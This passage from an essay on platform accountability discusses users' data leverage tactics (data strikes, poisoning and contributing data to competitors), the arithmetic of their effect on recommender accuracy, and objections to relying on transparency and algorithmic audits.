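Users can also put pressure on a company by changing what data it gets. *Data Leverage* (2020), by Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, describes three ways. In a data strike, people stop using a service, delete their data or block its collection. In data poisoning, they feed the service misleading data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer.

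How much a data strike hurts a company depends on how much its software improves with more data. Suppose a recommender makes 7% fewer errors each time its data double. Its errors would then rise by only about 1% if a tenth of users withheld their data, and by about 7.5% if half did. The company also keeps the benefit of the old data unless it retrains its models or has to delete them. People who leave the service hurt the company much more, because it can no longer show them advertisements.

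By the same arithmetic, contributing data looks more promising. If a small competitor has 1% as much data as the large platform and follows the same curve, and a tenth of the platform's users give the competitor copies of their data, it will have 11 times as much as before and make about 22% fewer errors. The platform loses nothing directly, but its users have a better alternative.

Audits could make both tactics more effective. Organisers need a specific demand, such as a language filter on YouTube, and later a way to know whether the company met it. Escher and colleagues propose using audits for both purposes. Data poisoning could interfere with audits, because misleading clicks would distort the feeds that auditors measure as well as the company's own models. As far as the published studies show, no one has yet combined either tactic with an audit on a large platform.

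### Objections

*Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that people too readily equate seeing a system with understanding and governing it. The article describes ten limits of transparency, including that it may have no connection to power. Exposure works only on those who can be shamed or punished. For example, it took lawsuits, not just publicity, to get Facebook to change its targeting options for housing advertisements.

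This is a good argument against relying on publication alone, but it doesn't show that audits are useless, because the people who sued Facebook needed evidence. In *Transparency to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that algorithms can't be held to account without a critical audience. In the housing case, civil rights groups were that audience. The audience also has to agree on what it wants. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, danah boyd told a meeting at the European Parliament in 2016 that accountability has no chance if people aren't clear about that. Civil rights groups had a law that defined discrimination in housing, but nobody has a comparable definition of a fair political feed.

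Audits can also make an unchanged system look more legitimate. If auditors found that TikTok treats Democrats and Republicans equally, TikTok could advertise the result. It would still decide how much political content each group sees, and the auditors would not have examined whether it should. The risk is greatest when the company helps choose the question, but it also exists in independent audits. Auditors can reduce it by testing a specific promise and stating plainly what they left out. Refusing to audit wouldn't solve the problem, because the company's own claims would go unchallenged.

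A platform can also change its software the day after an audit. Franck and Peitz note that ranking is a continuous series of design choices, which makes abuse hard to control afterwards. By the time a regulator proves that one version was biased, the company may be running another.

Rules about results are more robust than rules about code because they still apply when the code changes. Meta's housing settlement, for example, set targets for who saw an advertisement. The DMA similarly forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in shopping and app rankings, and from getting around its rules, but it doesn't regulate their power over recommendations in general. A one-off audit isn't enough to enforce rules about results, because compliance has to be measured regularly.

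The hardest objection to answer seems to be that power may move from platforms to auditors and regulators instead of users. The Justice Department negotiated Meta's housing targets, and the people who had missed out on the advertisements had no direct say. Unlike platforms, regulators at least answer to elected governments, and even an imperfect check on a company is worth having, though it isn't the same as control by users.

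Academic auditors aren't accountable to users either. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that their position gives them more power to speak than the families have. The families influenced the questions, but the researchers chose the methods and published the findings in English. An auditor who relies on donated data has a stronger reason to listen to users than one who uses sock puppets, because volunteers can uninstall the plugin if they dislike how the auditor uses it.
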